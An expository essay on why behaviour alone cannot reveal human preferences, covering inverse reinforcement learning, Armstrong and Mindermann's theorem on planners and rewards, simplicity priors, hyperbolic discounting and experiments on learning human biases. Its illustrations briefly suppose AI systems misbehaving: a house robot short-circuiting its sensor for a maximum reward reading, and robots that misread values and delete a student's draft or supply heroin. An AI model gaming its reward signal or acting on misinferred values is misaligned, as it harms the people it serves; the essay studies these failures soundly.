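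The original assistance game doesn't include this remedy. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the human in that game can actively teach the robot, but the ambiguity remains because the game considers only one environment. A robot that always behaves the same way has a similar problem. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study a leader who has to learn what a follower wants, such as a ranger planning patrols against poachers. They prove that in some games, even unlimited observations of the follower's response to one fixed plan are not enough to choose a good plan. If the leader deliberately varies the plan, as they propose, the leader's loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so halving the loss takes about four times as many.

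### Different beliefs, same act

So far, the woman has known how her environment works. If she doesn't know that the door sticks, the robot can learn little from her walk to the study about how much she minds getting stuck there. In general, people act on what they expect to happen, and the robot can observe neither their expectations nor their rewards.

Suppose a woman skips a dental check-up that would prevent a toothache next year, which she may or may not expect. She counts the time and discomfort of going as a loss of 1. She values the visit at the probability she gives the toothache, multiplied by how bad it would be and by the weight she gives to next year. In each row of this table the result is 0.72, which is less than the loss of 1, so she stays at home.

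| Why she skips the check-up | Chance she expects | How bad a toothache would be | Weight on next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| she underestimates the risk | 0.1 | 9 | 0.8 |
| she hardly minds toothache | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| she cares little about next year | 0.9 | 8 | 0.1 |

Even noisy choices wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because in all three the woman expects the visit to be worth 0.28 less than staying at home. But the right help depends on which explanation is true. If the true chance is 0.9, the woman in the top row would gain a lot from going, and the robot should tell her about the risk. The woman in the middle row already knows the risk and is right to stay at home, given what she values.

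Economists know this problem from *dynamic discrete choice*, the study of what people's decisions over time reveal about their preferences. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the field's standard model is mathematically the same as the usual noisy model in inverse reinforcement learning. Economists attribute the apparent randomness to passing tastes that the observer can't see, while machine-learning researchers assume a built-in preference for varied behaviour.

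Rawat and Rust state the general result that behaviour alone does not jointly identify a person's discount factor, rewards and beliefs. The two-room house has nine unknowns: the discount factor, four rewards and four probabilities for where each action leads. Her behaviour gives only two numbers, the probability that she walks from each room. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines the same problem in AI systems, whose picture of the world is also only partly identifiable from what they do.

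The usual way to close the gap is to assume *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This assumption would fail badly for the woman who underestimates her risk. If a robot knew how much weight she gives to next year, and assumed that she expects a toothache with the true probability of 0.9, it would conclude that the badness of a toothache for her is only 1, when it is really 9. It would then leave her alone, believing it was respecting her preferences.

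When the reward is known, behaviour can instead be used to infer a person's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server wants only to win the game. With some further restrictions on what the servers could believe, the researchers could infer from the servers' choices how they thought the direction of a serve affected their chances.

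Recovering both at once takes extra assumptions. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) cites a 2021 result that does this with exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that some factor affects one unknown but not another. For example, a leaflet about tooth decay might change the risk the woman expects without changing how much a toothache would hurt, but we can't confirm this from her behaviour.

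### Which predictions survive

Some predictions don't require knowing the true reward. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) examines when all the rewards that fit the data predict the same response to a change, assuming that the discount factor is known and people's beliefs are correct. The predictions are the same if the change adds a known amount to a payoff or removes an option. They generally differ if the dynamics change. They can also differ if a payoff changes by a percentage, because the size of the change then depends on the unknown payoff.

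Their study of American farmland compared two versions of a model of when landowners plant crops, which differed in their assumptions about the cost of switching land use. Both versions predicted the same long-run response to higher crop returns. But when the researchers raised the cost of replanting in both, as a fertiliser tax might, the two predicted changes in opposite directions. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues find that the data determine only a narrow set of such predictions, and they study how much can still be learned about the rest.

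A helper also needs to know how much better off people will be. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues prove that being able to predict what people will do is necessary for this, but not sufficient. The check-up example shows why, even without the assumption that beliefs are correct. If someone pays the woman 0.3 to go, she will go in all three cases, because 0.72 + 0.3 is more than 1. But she gains 5.78 if she underestimated the risk, and only 0.02 if she hardly minds toothache.

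## Why behaviour alone cannot reveal what an imperfect human wants

The woman who skipped her check-up did what she thought was best, even if she misjudged the risk. People often fail to do what they think is best because they forget things, follow habits or put off what they meant to do. A robot helping such people has to work out both what they want and how they go wrong in pursuing it, from their behaviour alone.

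Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's preferences from their irrationality, however much of it the robot sees. This is a no-free-lunch theorem, a result showing that no method does well on every problem without prior assumptions. Researchers usually deal with this limit by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this doesn't work here, a claim harder to establish than the first.

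### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. One is her reward function R, which gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. The other is her planner p, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy π:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The planner contains all her skill, habits and biases. A perfectly rational person's planner returns the best policy for any reward function, while a forgetful person's planner often returns a worse one. Rawat and Rust also treat behaviour as a function of rewards, beliefs and a discount factor. They know the function because they assume that people maximise, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's robot doesn't know which planner the person has.

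A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann give the robot the whole policy at the start, to set aside the difficulty of learning from limited data. The robot can then predict what the woman will do in any situation, and only has to find the right pair.

Knowing the policy does not narrow down the reward, because for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. The robot learns little about the planner either, since it can rule out only planners that never return π.

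Watching an imperfect human in more environments doesn't help reveal what she wants, though it would if she were perfectly rational. A planner that ignores the reward can reproduce whatever she does in a new environment.

### Five explanations of a cup of coffee

The smallest useful example has one state, a kitchen at breakfast, and two actions, making coffee and making tea. A woman always makes coffee. She would enjoy tea more (0.8, against 0.2 for coffee), but coffee is a habit, and she would switch only if tea were better by more than 1. All the explanations in this table predict that she makes coffee every morning.

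| Explanation | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | How she chooses | What a robot should make for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the truth | 0.2 | 0.8 | coffee, unless tea is better by more than 1 | tea |
| the truth with its signs flipped | −0.2 | −0.8 | coffee, unless tea is worse by more than 1 | coffee |
| indifferent | 0 | 0 | coffee, whatever the rewards | either |
| greedy | 1 | 0 | the drink with the higher reward | coffee |
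| anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | the drink with the lower reward | tea |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. Anyone who knows a person's policy π can construct them without knowing anything else about the person. The indifferent pair combines a planner that always returns π with a reward of zero for everything. The greedy pair has a reward function, R_π, that gives 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The anti-greedy pair reverses both parts, with −R_π as its reward function and a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. This pair recommends tea only by accident, since it would have done so even if the woman had loved coffee.

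The flipped pair comes from a general recipe. For any planner p, define its negative by −p(R) = p(−R). Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

so every compatible pair has a twin with the opposite reward. Under one, the woman pursues her goals with some success. Under the other, she has the opposite goals and is just as bad at pursuing them as the first woman is good.

### How much the robot could lose

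A robot that can't rule out any reward function might still try to limit the damage. Suppose it makes one drink, either coffee or tea. The most it can lose is 2, by making tea for someone who values coffee at 1 and tea at −1. If it chooses by coin flip instead, its expected reward is 0. The right drink would have earned 1, so its regret is 1. The regret is the same if the person values tea at 1 and coffee at −1.

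No other odds do better in the worst case. If the robot makes coffee with probability q, its regret is 2(1 − q) with the coffee-lover and 2q with the tea-lover. The two regrets add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more.

The general proof works the same way. Write μ for the robot's policy and V_R(μ) for its expected total reward under R. Reversing every reward turns the best policy into the worst, and whatever μ earns under R it loses under −R. The two regrets therefore add up to the difference between the best and worst policies:

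$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mu, R) + \mathrm{Reg}(\mu, -R) = \max_{\mu'} V_R(\mu') - \min_{\mu'} V_R(\mu')$$

At least one of the regrets must be at least half this difference. Choosing the R with the largest difference shows that every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann took this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents whose observed reward may be false. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reading. The robot could bake cakes instead, but the reading for cakes might be the false one. The paper proves that without any limit on how the readings can be wrong, the bound applies to every policy. A robot that doesn't know a person's planner has much the same difficulty in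 learning that person's reward.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proved a similar theorem in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In the simplest example, an agent moves between two states but doesn't know which one gives reward. The best it can do is alternate between them, so it loses half the reward it could have earned.

The bound covers only the worst case. A robot with good reason to think the woman usually picks what she likes can expect to do much better than a coin flip. But that reason has to come from something other than her policy, because the same policy is also consistent with her always picking what she dislikes.

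### Fewer planners, same problem

The theorem allows very strange planners, so it is natural to suspect that the trouble would disappear if we considered only realistic ones. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, found a similar ambiguity in a much narrower model. It describes people who compare two answers from an AI system, the kind of data that companies use to train language models. The logarithm of the odds that a person picks answer A over answer B has two parts:

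$$\text{log-odds} = \text{default} + \text{attention} \times \text{true difference in value}$$

The default is a tendency to pick A regardless of its merits, for example because it is longer. Attention is how much of the real difference the person notices.

Suppose people pick A 73% of the time, which makes the log-odds 1. A could be better by 1, with attention of 1 and no default. It could also be better by 10, with a difference that is hard to see and attention of only 0.1. Or it could be worse by 1, with attention of 1 and a default of 2 in its favour. With more votes, we could estimate the log-odds more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which explanation is right. Xing proved that for any candidate values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults fits the data exactly, so a larger model or more votes of the same kind won't help.

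Ruling out defaults would show that A is better, but not by how much, because attention could still vary between comparisons. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reports a similar limit for people who are still learning to act well. If the robot assumes only that a person's average regret shrinks towards zero over time, it can work out which action she most prefers in each state, but it generally learns nothing about how she ranks the others.

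### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Infinitely many curves pass through any set of measurements, and scientists prefer the simple ones. This preference for simple explanations is known as Occam's razor, and Armstrong and Mindermann use a very general mathematical version of it. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A million random digits almost always need a program about as long as the digits themselves. A robot could give pairs with shorter programs a higher starting probability, for example by halving it for each extra bit.

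Favouring pairs with short programs does not rule out the degenerate pairs, because a few extra lines can turn a program for any compatible pair into a program for a degenerate one. Take the simplest compatible pair, (p\*, R\*). Running p\* on R\* gives the policy π. Adding the instruction "return π whatever the reward" gives the indifferent planner, and a reward of zero completes the pair. For the greedy pair, the extra lines are "give 1 for doing what π does" and "take the action with the highest reward". Negating that reward and taking the action with the lowest reward instead gives the anti-greedy pair.

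Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language *c-reasonable* if these conversions, and the sign flip, never add more than c bits. In such a language, writing p_π for the indifferent planner,

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p^*, R^*) + c$$

and the same holds for the other two degenerate pairs. If the simplest compatible pair took a million bits and c were 500, each degenerate pair would take at most 1,000,500.

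Flipping the signs of the true pair also adds at most c bits, as does flipping them back, so the true pair and its opposite differ in complexity by at most c. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that complexity can't distinguish a reasonable reward function from its negative.

This is a little too strong as a statement about probabilities. If each extra bit halves the probability, a difference of ten bits makes one pair about a thousand times as likely as the other. But the proof doesn't show which pair has the shorter program, and that could depend on an arbitrary convention. If a computer stored positive numbers the way an ordinary one stores negative numbers, a circuit that computes the true pair on the ordinary computer would compute the flipped pair on this one.

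### The part that isn't proved

The degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity, but nothing so far shows that the true pair isn't the simplest of all. If it were, we might find it using Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, and they conjecture that any reasonable pair is well above the minimum complexity. They don't expect a proof, since a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably solve the whole problem.

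One of their three arguments is that human biases contain a lot of detail. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to include facts like this for every bias and every person.

People also disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When two psychologists tested people on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, the participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable account of what a person wants and how they choose would have to settle such disputes, and their behaviour alone doesn't provide enough information to do so.

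Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour, without success.

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt the conjecture. Human behaviour comes from a large and messy brain, so every program that reproduces it will be long. But if people really do work by pursuing goals with a flawed planner, the shortest of these programs might already contain the right split between goals and mistakes. The degenerate pairs, which all have to include a way to produce π, would then be slightly longer than the true pair.

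The reply is that the true pair has to contain more information than the policy, because it also determines how far the woman falls short of her own goals in every situation. In the coffee example, she falls short by 0.6 each morning. Under the degenerate pairs, the shortfall is constant, at 0 for the indifferent and greedy pairs and 1 for the anti-greedy pair. A pair that describes both her behaviour and her mistakes should therefore take more bits than one that describes only her behaviour, just as a compressed file of two unrelated pictures has to be larger than a file of one.

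This reply assumes that no short program can work out her mistakes from her behaviour. Nobody has found such a program, but that is fairly weak evidence, since nobody has found the complete laws of physics either. In the published reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), a conference referee made a similar complaint about an earlier draft, calling the assumption strong and unjustified. The referee found the explanation in the response convincing and raised the paper's score.

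### Other measures of simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the difference in complexity is never more than a fixed number of bits, but that number can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the program for the true pair is the single digit 0 and every other pair needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this, so they limit their results to reasonable languages. Such a contrived language would be little help to the robot's designer, who would have to know the true pair already to write it.

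A more serious worry is that c might be large even in ordinary languages. The same referee pointed out that the number of pairs within the allowed margin grows exponentially with the margin, so being among them means little if c is large. The referee asked for an upper limit on c, but the later version of the paper doesn't give one. It calls a language reasonable if its c is "intuitively low enough". But the operations involved are very basic. In most languages, a short loop can find the action with the highest reward.

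Another option is to count a program's running time as well as its length. The greedy pair looks slow, because its planner has to run the whole policy once for each action it considers. The indifferent pair has no such delay, because it runs the policy only once and doesn't use the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that the greedy pair can avoid the delay if planners can read a reward function's source code. A few extra lines in the planner can recognise the reward for doing what π does and run π directly.

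One could also require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would rule out all three degenerate pairs. But a robot could then use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest, dividing the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion. Each new rule of this kind excludes some bad pairs but leaves others that are nearly as bad.

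### Does the argument prove too much?

Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and they can construct degenerate pairs too. One such pair is a universe that started out empty and a single law that lists everything that happens. If such examples show that Occam's razor fails, they seem to show that it fails in physics as well, where it has worked very well.

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could tell the two theories apart. Physicists can ignore the difference, since an engineer gets the same predictions from either. Two accounts of someone's preferences can also predict exactly the same behaviour, but here the difference matters, because an AI that maximises one will act very differently from an AI that maximises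 the other.

The discussion of that essay includes an example with two accounts of what a man wants. In the first, he doesn't really want the coffee he drinks every day, and drinks it because of some weakness. In the second, he really wants heroin, because he would seek it out once he had tried it, and his failure to try it is a mistake. Both accounts can fit everything he does, but an AI would help him drink less coffee if it believed the first and bring him heroin if it believed the second.

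Physicists need to predict what will happen, but also to work out what would have happened under different conditions, and a law that only lists events is useless for that. They can often test their answers by setting up those conditions and watching. The robot in the theorem can't learn anything more this way, because it already knows what the person would do in every situation.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described how we can predict something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. But in *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong wants to ascribe preferences to people in order to satisfy them, and the simplest way to predict someone need not be the best guide to what would satisfy her.

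### Looking beyond behaviour

The theorem is about policies, and two people with the same policy can be thinking different things. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only with one particular hand, which is unlikely. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls.

Alice may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. These two rewards are opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we might find out which reward she has by reading the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

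This works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest. Neurons don't have names, so a scientist looking for preferences in a person's brain has to decide which activity counts as a preference, which as a belief and which as a mistake. Brain data could make some of these labels far more plausible than others, so the theorem doesn't show that a person's preferences are unknowable. But the scientist still needs some idea of what a preference looks like before she can recognise one.

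Timing is easier to measure. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice gave 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The time people took to choose gave 0.035 bits about how much closer it was. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

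The choices lack this information, and a robot could use it to tell a near-tie from a large difference that people fail to notice. But the researchers in this experiment had set the angles themselves, so they could check what a slow answer meant. Nobody can check a person's preferences that way. If the woman takes a long time to choose between coffee and tea, she might like them equally, or she might just be tired.

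She could also tell the robot, "I wish I drank less coffee." For a robot that knows nothing about planners, this remark is just more behaviour to interpret. She might mean it, or she might be repeating what her doctor told her. Treating it as evidence of her wishes is usually sensible, but doing so requires assumptions about when people are honest and when they know what they want.

### Do people have planners at all?

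Turner describes human values as influences on decisions, which he calls shards, each making certain thoughts and actions more or less likely. He rejects the picture of a person as a reward function plus a planner. Someone who likes ice cream has an influence that pushes her towards buying it. Turner argues that an influence that always pushes her to buy ice cream is a liking for ice cream, and can't be a desire to avoid it that always misfires. He concludes that goals and rationality aren't entirely separate in people.

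If he is right, the sign-flipped pair isn't a serious description of anyone, and a robot should ignore it. But his view is a theory of how minds work, which the robot can't derive from a policy. Someone has to build it into the robot, as Armstrong and Mindermann say.

Turner's view also leaves open the harder question of which influences on a person the robot should serve and which it should help her overcome. Suppose that one influence makes the woman reach for the coffee and another makes her wish she had made tea. If people don't come with a reward function, brain research might reveal every influence on her choices and still not tell us which one the robot should serve. That would be a bigger problem for the assistance game than the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because they assume that she has a true θ which the robot can't find, and here there might be no such θ.

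### How people manage it

People infer what others want all the time, and they often agree with each other and with the person herself. If someone walks back into the house, looks around and pats her pockets, most of us would guess that she wants her keys, not that she likes patting her pockets.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't dispute this. The theorem applies to people as well as machines, so they infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, don't come from observation alone. Evolution may have supplied some of them, and people may also understand other people partly by treating them as versions of themselves. The assumptions feel so natural that it's hard to notice we are making them. Judging a person's wishes seems easy, as recognising a face does, but it is hard to write a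 program that does either.

Engineers can use these shared assumptions without writing them down. Suppose a company wants to remove clickbait from its website. Clickbait is roughly what people click on but wouldn't really want to see, so its definition involves a judgement about preferences as well as behaviour. The engineers label some examples, train a network on them and correct its errors, relying at each step on their own sense of what readers want. The filter may work well, but it hasn't learned the readers' preferences from clicks alone.

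Our success at working out what other people want is good evidence that there are workable assumptions linking behaviour to wants. It is weaker evidence that those assumptions are right in detail, because people who share a blind spot will agree with each other about it. These assumptions may also work less well for someone from a very different culture, or for choices that no one has faced before.

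### What the robot believes without a human model

The robot's human model in an assistance game turns each candidate reward function into a policy, so it is a planner, usually with some randomness added. When the robot doesn't know the planner, it has to average over all the planners it considers possible:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the left-hand side is undefined until someone supplies P(p), the probability of each planner. Without it, the robot can't apply Bayes' rule and has no belief about θ beyond its prior.

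This choice can determine what the robot concludes. Suppose the robot thinks the woman is equally likely to prefer coffee or tea. It also assigns probability w to her always making the drink she likes, and 1 − w to her always making the other one. When the robot sees her make coffee, its belief that she likes coffee becomes exactly w. If the designer set w at 0.9, the robot is 90% confident that she likes coffee, and if the designer set it at 0.1, the robot is 90% confident that she likes tea. Watching her make another thousand cups of coffee doesn't change this belief, because both remaining explanations predict coffee every time.

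The Boltzmann formula gives the same probabilities for a single choice if β and all the values change sign together. A robot that takes β to be positive avoids this ambiguity by assuming in advance that people tend to choose what they like. That assumption is very reasonable, but it comes from the designer, not the data.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be without a further premise. In the assistance game, the missing premise is the human model, and stipulating that the two players share R doesn't supply it.

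Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, accept the theorem and try to supply the missing information with examples of behaviour for which the reward is already known. They train a network on these examples to infer reward directly from behaviour, without an explicit planner. The network can learn from very clumsy behaviour and even from gestures. But someone has to know the right rewards for the training examples, and the people the robot meets later have to make the same kinds of mistakes as the people in those examples.

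## The assumptions that connect behaviour to values

Before a network can learn from examples of behaviour labelled with the right rewards, someone has to decide which people got what they wanted and which made a mistake. This decision requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, and different assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person.

### A resolution and a slice of cake

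On Monday a woman resolves to diet. At a party on Friday she eats a slice of cake, and on Saturday she regrets it. The robot that does her shopping has a record of all this and must decide whether to buy cake for next Friday.

| What the robot assumes | What it concludes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| she is fully rational | she prefers eating the cake to skipping it | buys cake |
| she is Boltzmann-rational, and the resolution counts as a choice | she values the two about equally | either |
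| she gives too much weight to the near future | she prefers skipping it | buys no cake |
| her later verdict is right | she prefers skipping it | buys no cake |
| she wants what she says she wants | on Monday, to lose weight; on Friday, cake | depends on the day |

If she is fully rational, it is easy to explain the cake but hard to explain the resolution. A rational planner in the standard model discounts exponentially, so a four-day delay shrinks the value of both options by the same factor and can't reverse their order. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that no other form of discounting has this property. The robot would therefore have to suppose that she learned something new during the week or made the resolution for some other reason, such as pleasing her doctor.

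If the robot assumes Boltzmann rationality, it will conclude that one of the two acts was probably a slip, but it can't tell which. With one choice each way and no prior leaning, its best estimate is that she is indifferent. If it ignored resolutions and saw her eat cake at seven of ten parties, it would estimate (with β = 1) that eating cake is worth ln(7/3), or about 0.85, more to her than skipping it.

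The third row uses a bias that psychologists have studied closely. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward that is d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how impatient the person is. Suppose k is 1, the cake gives her 6 on Friday, and skipping it gives her an unknown benefit H on Saturday. On Monday the cake is four days away and the benefit five, so her resolution means that H/6 was more than 6/5. On Friday she ate the cake, so H/2 was less than 6. Together these give

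$$7.2 < H < 12$$

So before discounting, she values skipping the cake more than eating it, but not by enough to resist the cake. The robot can infer this only from both acts together.

Her verdict on Saturday gives the same answer without any theory of discounting. But by Saturday the pleasure is over and only the downside remains, so the verdict may be as one-sided as Friday's choice. In ten years she might wish she had eaten more cake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values.

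Relying on what she says she wants is even simpler, but the robot can't learn from that alone how she would trade one want against another. She said "I want to lose weight" on Monday and "I want some cake" on Friday, and the robot can't infer from either remark how much weight loss she would give up for cake.

### Why more observation doesn't settle it

An assumption about the value of k is an ordinary empirical one, because its predictions could turn out false. Many people would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. A psychologist can offer the woman choices like these and estimate k from her answers.

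But the robot uses the hyperbolic model both to predict what she will do and to decide what she really wants, which it takes to be given by the undiscounted values, 6 and H. Another robot could use the same formula with the same k but treat caring more about the near future as part of her values. It would make the same predictions about her behaviour at every party, but it would buy the cake because it would conclude that she really does want it on Friday.

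We can use evidence to choose between them once we agree on what counts as evidence. If everyone accepted that her calm judgement a year later was authoritative, researchers could test which robot predicted it better. The test would then rest on the normative assumption that this later judgement is authoritative. We can give reasons for preferring some of these assumptions to others, but those reasons eventually rely on another judgement about what matters.

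### Donuts and a vegetarian café

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, developed an algorithm based on the third row of the table. Their example resembles the diet example. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, but goes into a donut shop on the way. Beth, who has similar tastes, takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop and reaches the café.

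Both women discount hyperbolically. Alice is *naive*, which means she plans as if her later self will weigh things the way she does now. Beth is *sophisticated* and predicts her later choices correctly. In the model, the expected utility of an action a in state s, seen from a delay of d steps, is

$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

U is the undiscounted utility and a′ is the next action the planner expects to take. A naive planner predicts a′ as if the delay still applied, while a sophisticated one sets the delay to zero, as it will be when the time comes to take that action. The algorithm uses Bayes' rule to find which of many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount rates, noise levels and planner types fit the observed route.

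In one test, a person went to the donut shop twice and the café once. A model that didn't allow for time-inconsistency inferred that the person preferred donuts. The model of Evans and colleagues assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café, because the person took Beth's long detour on the one trip to the café. When 50 people judged the same three trips, 27 (54%) chose the café. Evans and colleagues count this as support for their model, and it shows that people don't simply equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one. But the split is nearly even, so it is weak evidence that people interpret such cases in the same way.

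Their other experiments suggest that people start from a guess about what someone likes. Participants who had already seen Alice walk to the café twice thought she got a donut because she was tempted. Participants without that background more often thought that she didn't know about a nearer donut shop, or that she preferred the one she went to.

If an observer knows a person's bias, the person's biased behaviour can reveal more about their values than rational behaviour would. *Human irrationality* describes a person who can go for one of two prizes near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever prize is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the prizes. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

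A robot that assumes the wrong bias can infer the wrong values. In an example from *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019), a student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but ends up working through the night and misses the deadline. She underestimated the work, but a robot that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing all night. It might then delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

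### What philosophers added

Philosophers worked on versions of this problem long before programmers did. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their theorem to the gap between "is" and "ought", which comes from Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). The match isn't perfect, because "she wants to lose weight" describes her mind and so is an "is" statement. The "ought" comes in when she wants two incompatible things and the robot has to choose which to serve.

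Hume also thought a desire could be unreasonable only if it rested on a false belief, including a false belief about how to get something. He said that preferring one's own lesser good to one's greater good isn't contrary to reason. On this view, the robot may correct the woman if she thinks the cake is sugar-free. If she knows exactly what she is eating, she has made no error of reason, and the robot can't use Hume's account to decide which of her desires to help.

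Donald Davidson, in "Radical Interpretation" (1973), imagined someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language. What the speaker says depends on what her words mean and on what she believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Similarly, a person's behaviour depends on both their reward and their planner, and an observer knows neither. Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*, which tells the interpreter to assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards. He thought interpreters had to assume this, because a creature that was wrong about nearly everything wouldn't have recognisable beliefs at all.

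Charity rules out the sign-flipped woman, who hates everything she pursues, but it doesn't settle the case of the cake. Davidson accepted that people sometimes act against their own better judgement, so an interpreter can charitably suppose either that the woman changed her mind or that her will was weak. On both readings she is rational most of the time.

David Lewis started from more evidence in his own "Radical Interpretation" (1974). He supposed that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl, including what is going on in his brain, and asked how these facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. The answer has to satisfy several principles at once. Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, they should be ones we might have had if we had lived his life, and his beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say.

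Lewis's version of charity applies to desires directly, so it counts against a reward function that values indigestion. For the dieter, though, the principles conflict. Her wish for cake gives her a reason for what she did on Friday, but what she says most of the week suggests that she thinks skipping the cake would be better. Someone has to decide how much weight to give each principle. Lewis believed that if two very different interpretations perfectly satisfied all the known principles, this would only show that we had more principles to find. He may be right, but a robot can use only the ones we have.

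Dennett's *intentional stance* treats a creature as a rational agent with the beliefs and desires it ought to have, and is judged only by whether its predictions succeed. This test excludes any account of the woman that predicts badly. Dennett accepted, however, that two accounts might predict equally well, with no deeper fact to settle which is right. That isn't a problem for someone who only wants to predict her, but the shopping robot still has to decide whether to buy the cake.

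### Learning the bias from data

Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that data and a few weak assumptions, drawn from people's shared judgements about what is irrational, would be enough to infer values from behaviour. But their example of two poker programs relies on reading a player's code instead of using judgements that observers share.

Shah and colleagues tried to infer people's rewards without assuming any particular bias. They simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were optimal, while others were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, or were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each type also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The researchers trained a neural network with a built-in planning procedure to learn how each type turned rewards into moves, then ran it in reverse to find the rewards behind new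 behaviour.

The method still assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This doesn't exclude the sign-flipped pair, so Shah and colleagues also either gave the network the true rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 examples, or assumed that people are close to optimal and trained the network to imitate an optimal planner before giving it any real behaviour.

Each method's score was the true reward earned by planning with its inferred reward, as a share of the best possible true reward. Averaged over all twelve types, a network that assumed optimal behaviour scored 67% and one that assumed Boltzmann rationality scored 80%. The methods that learned the bias scored 90% with known rewards and 86% with the near-optimal start.

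Shah and colleagues were still pessimistic, because neural networks planned poorly. An exact planning algorithm that assumed rationality beat the network trained on known rewards for all six types without noise, even the biased ones. But it did badly with most of the noisy types and averaged only 72% overall, so the researchers' remark that inaccurate planning "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the bias seems too strong.

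Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted moves after the walls of the grid had changed, and the results for the optimal type were more surprising.

| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Share of the best reward |
|---|---|---|
| exact planner, assumes rationality | 26% | 98% |
| learned planner, some rewards known | 62% | 87% |
| learned planner, no known rewards and no near-optimal start | 72% | 3% |

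The method in the bottom row made the best predictions but found an almost worthless reward. The exact planner's low score for prediction is partly an artefact, since several moves are often equally good, but that doesn't explain the 3%. Without an assumption tying the planner to the reward, the network could fit the behaviour while learning nothing useful about what the person wanted.

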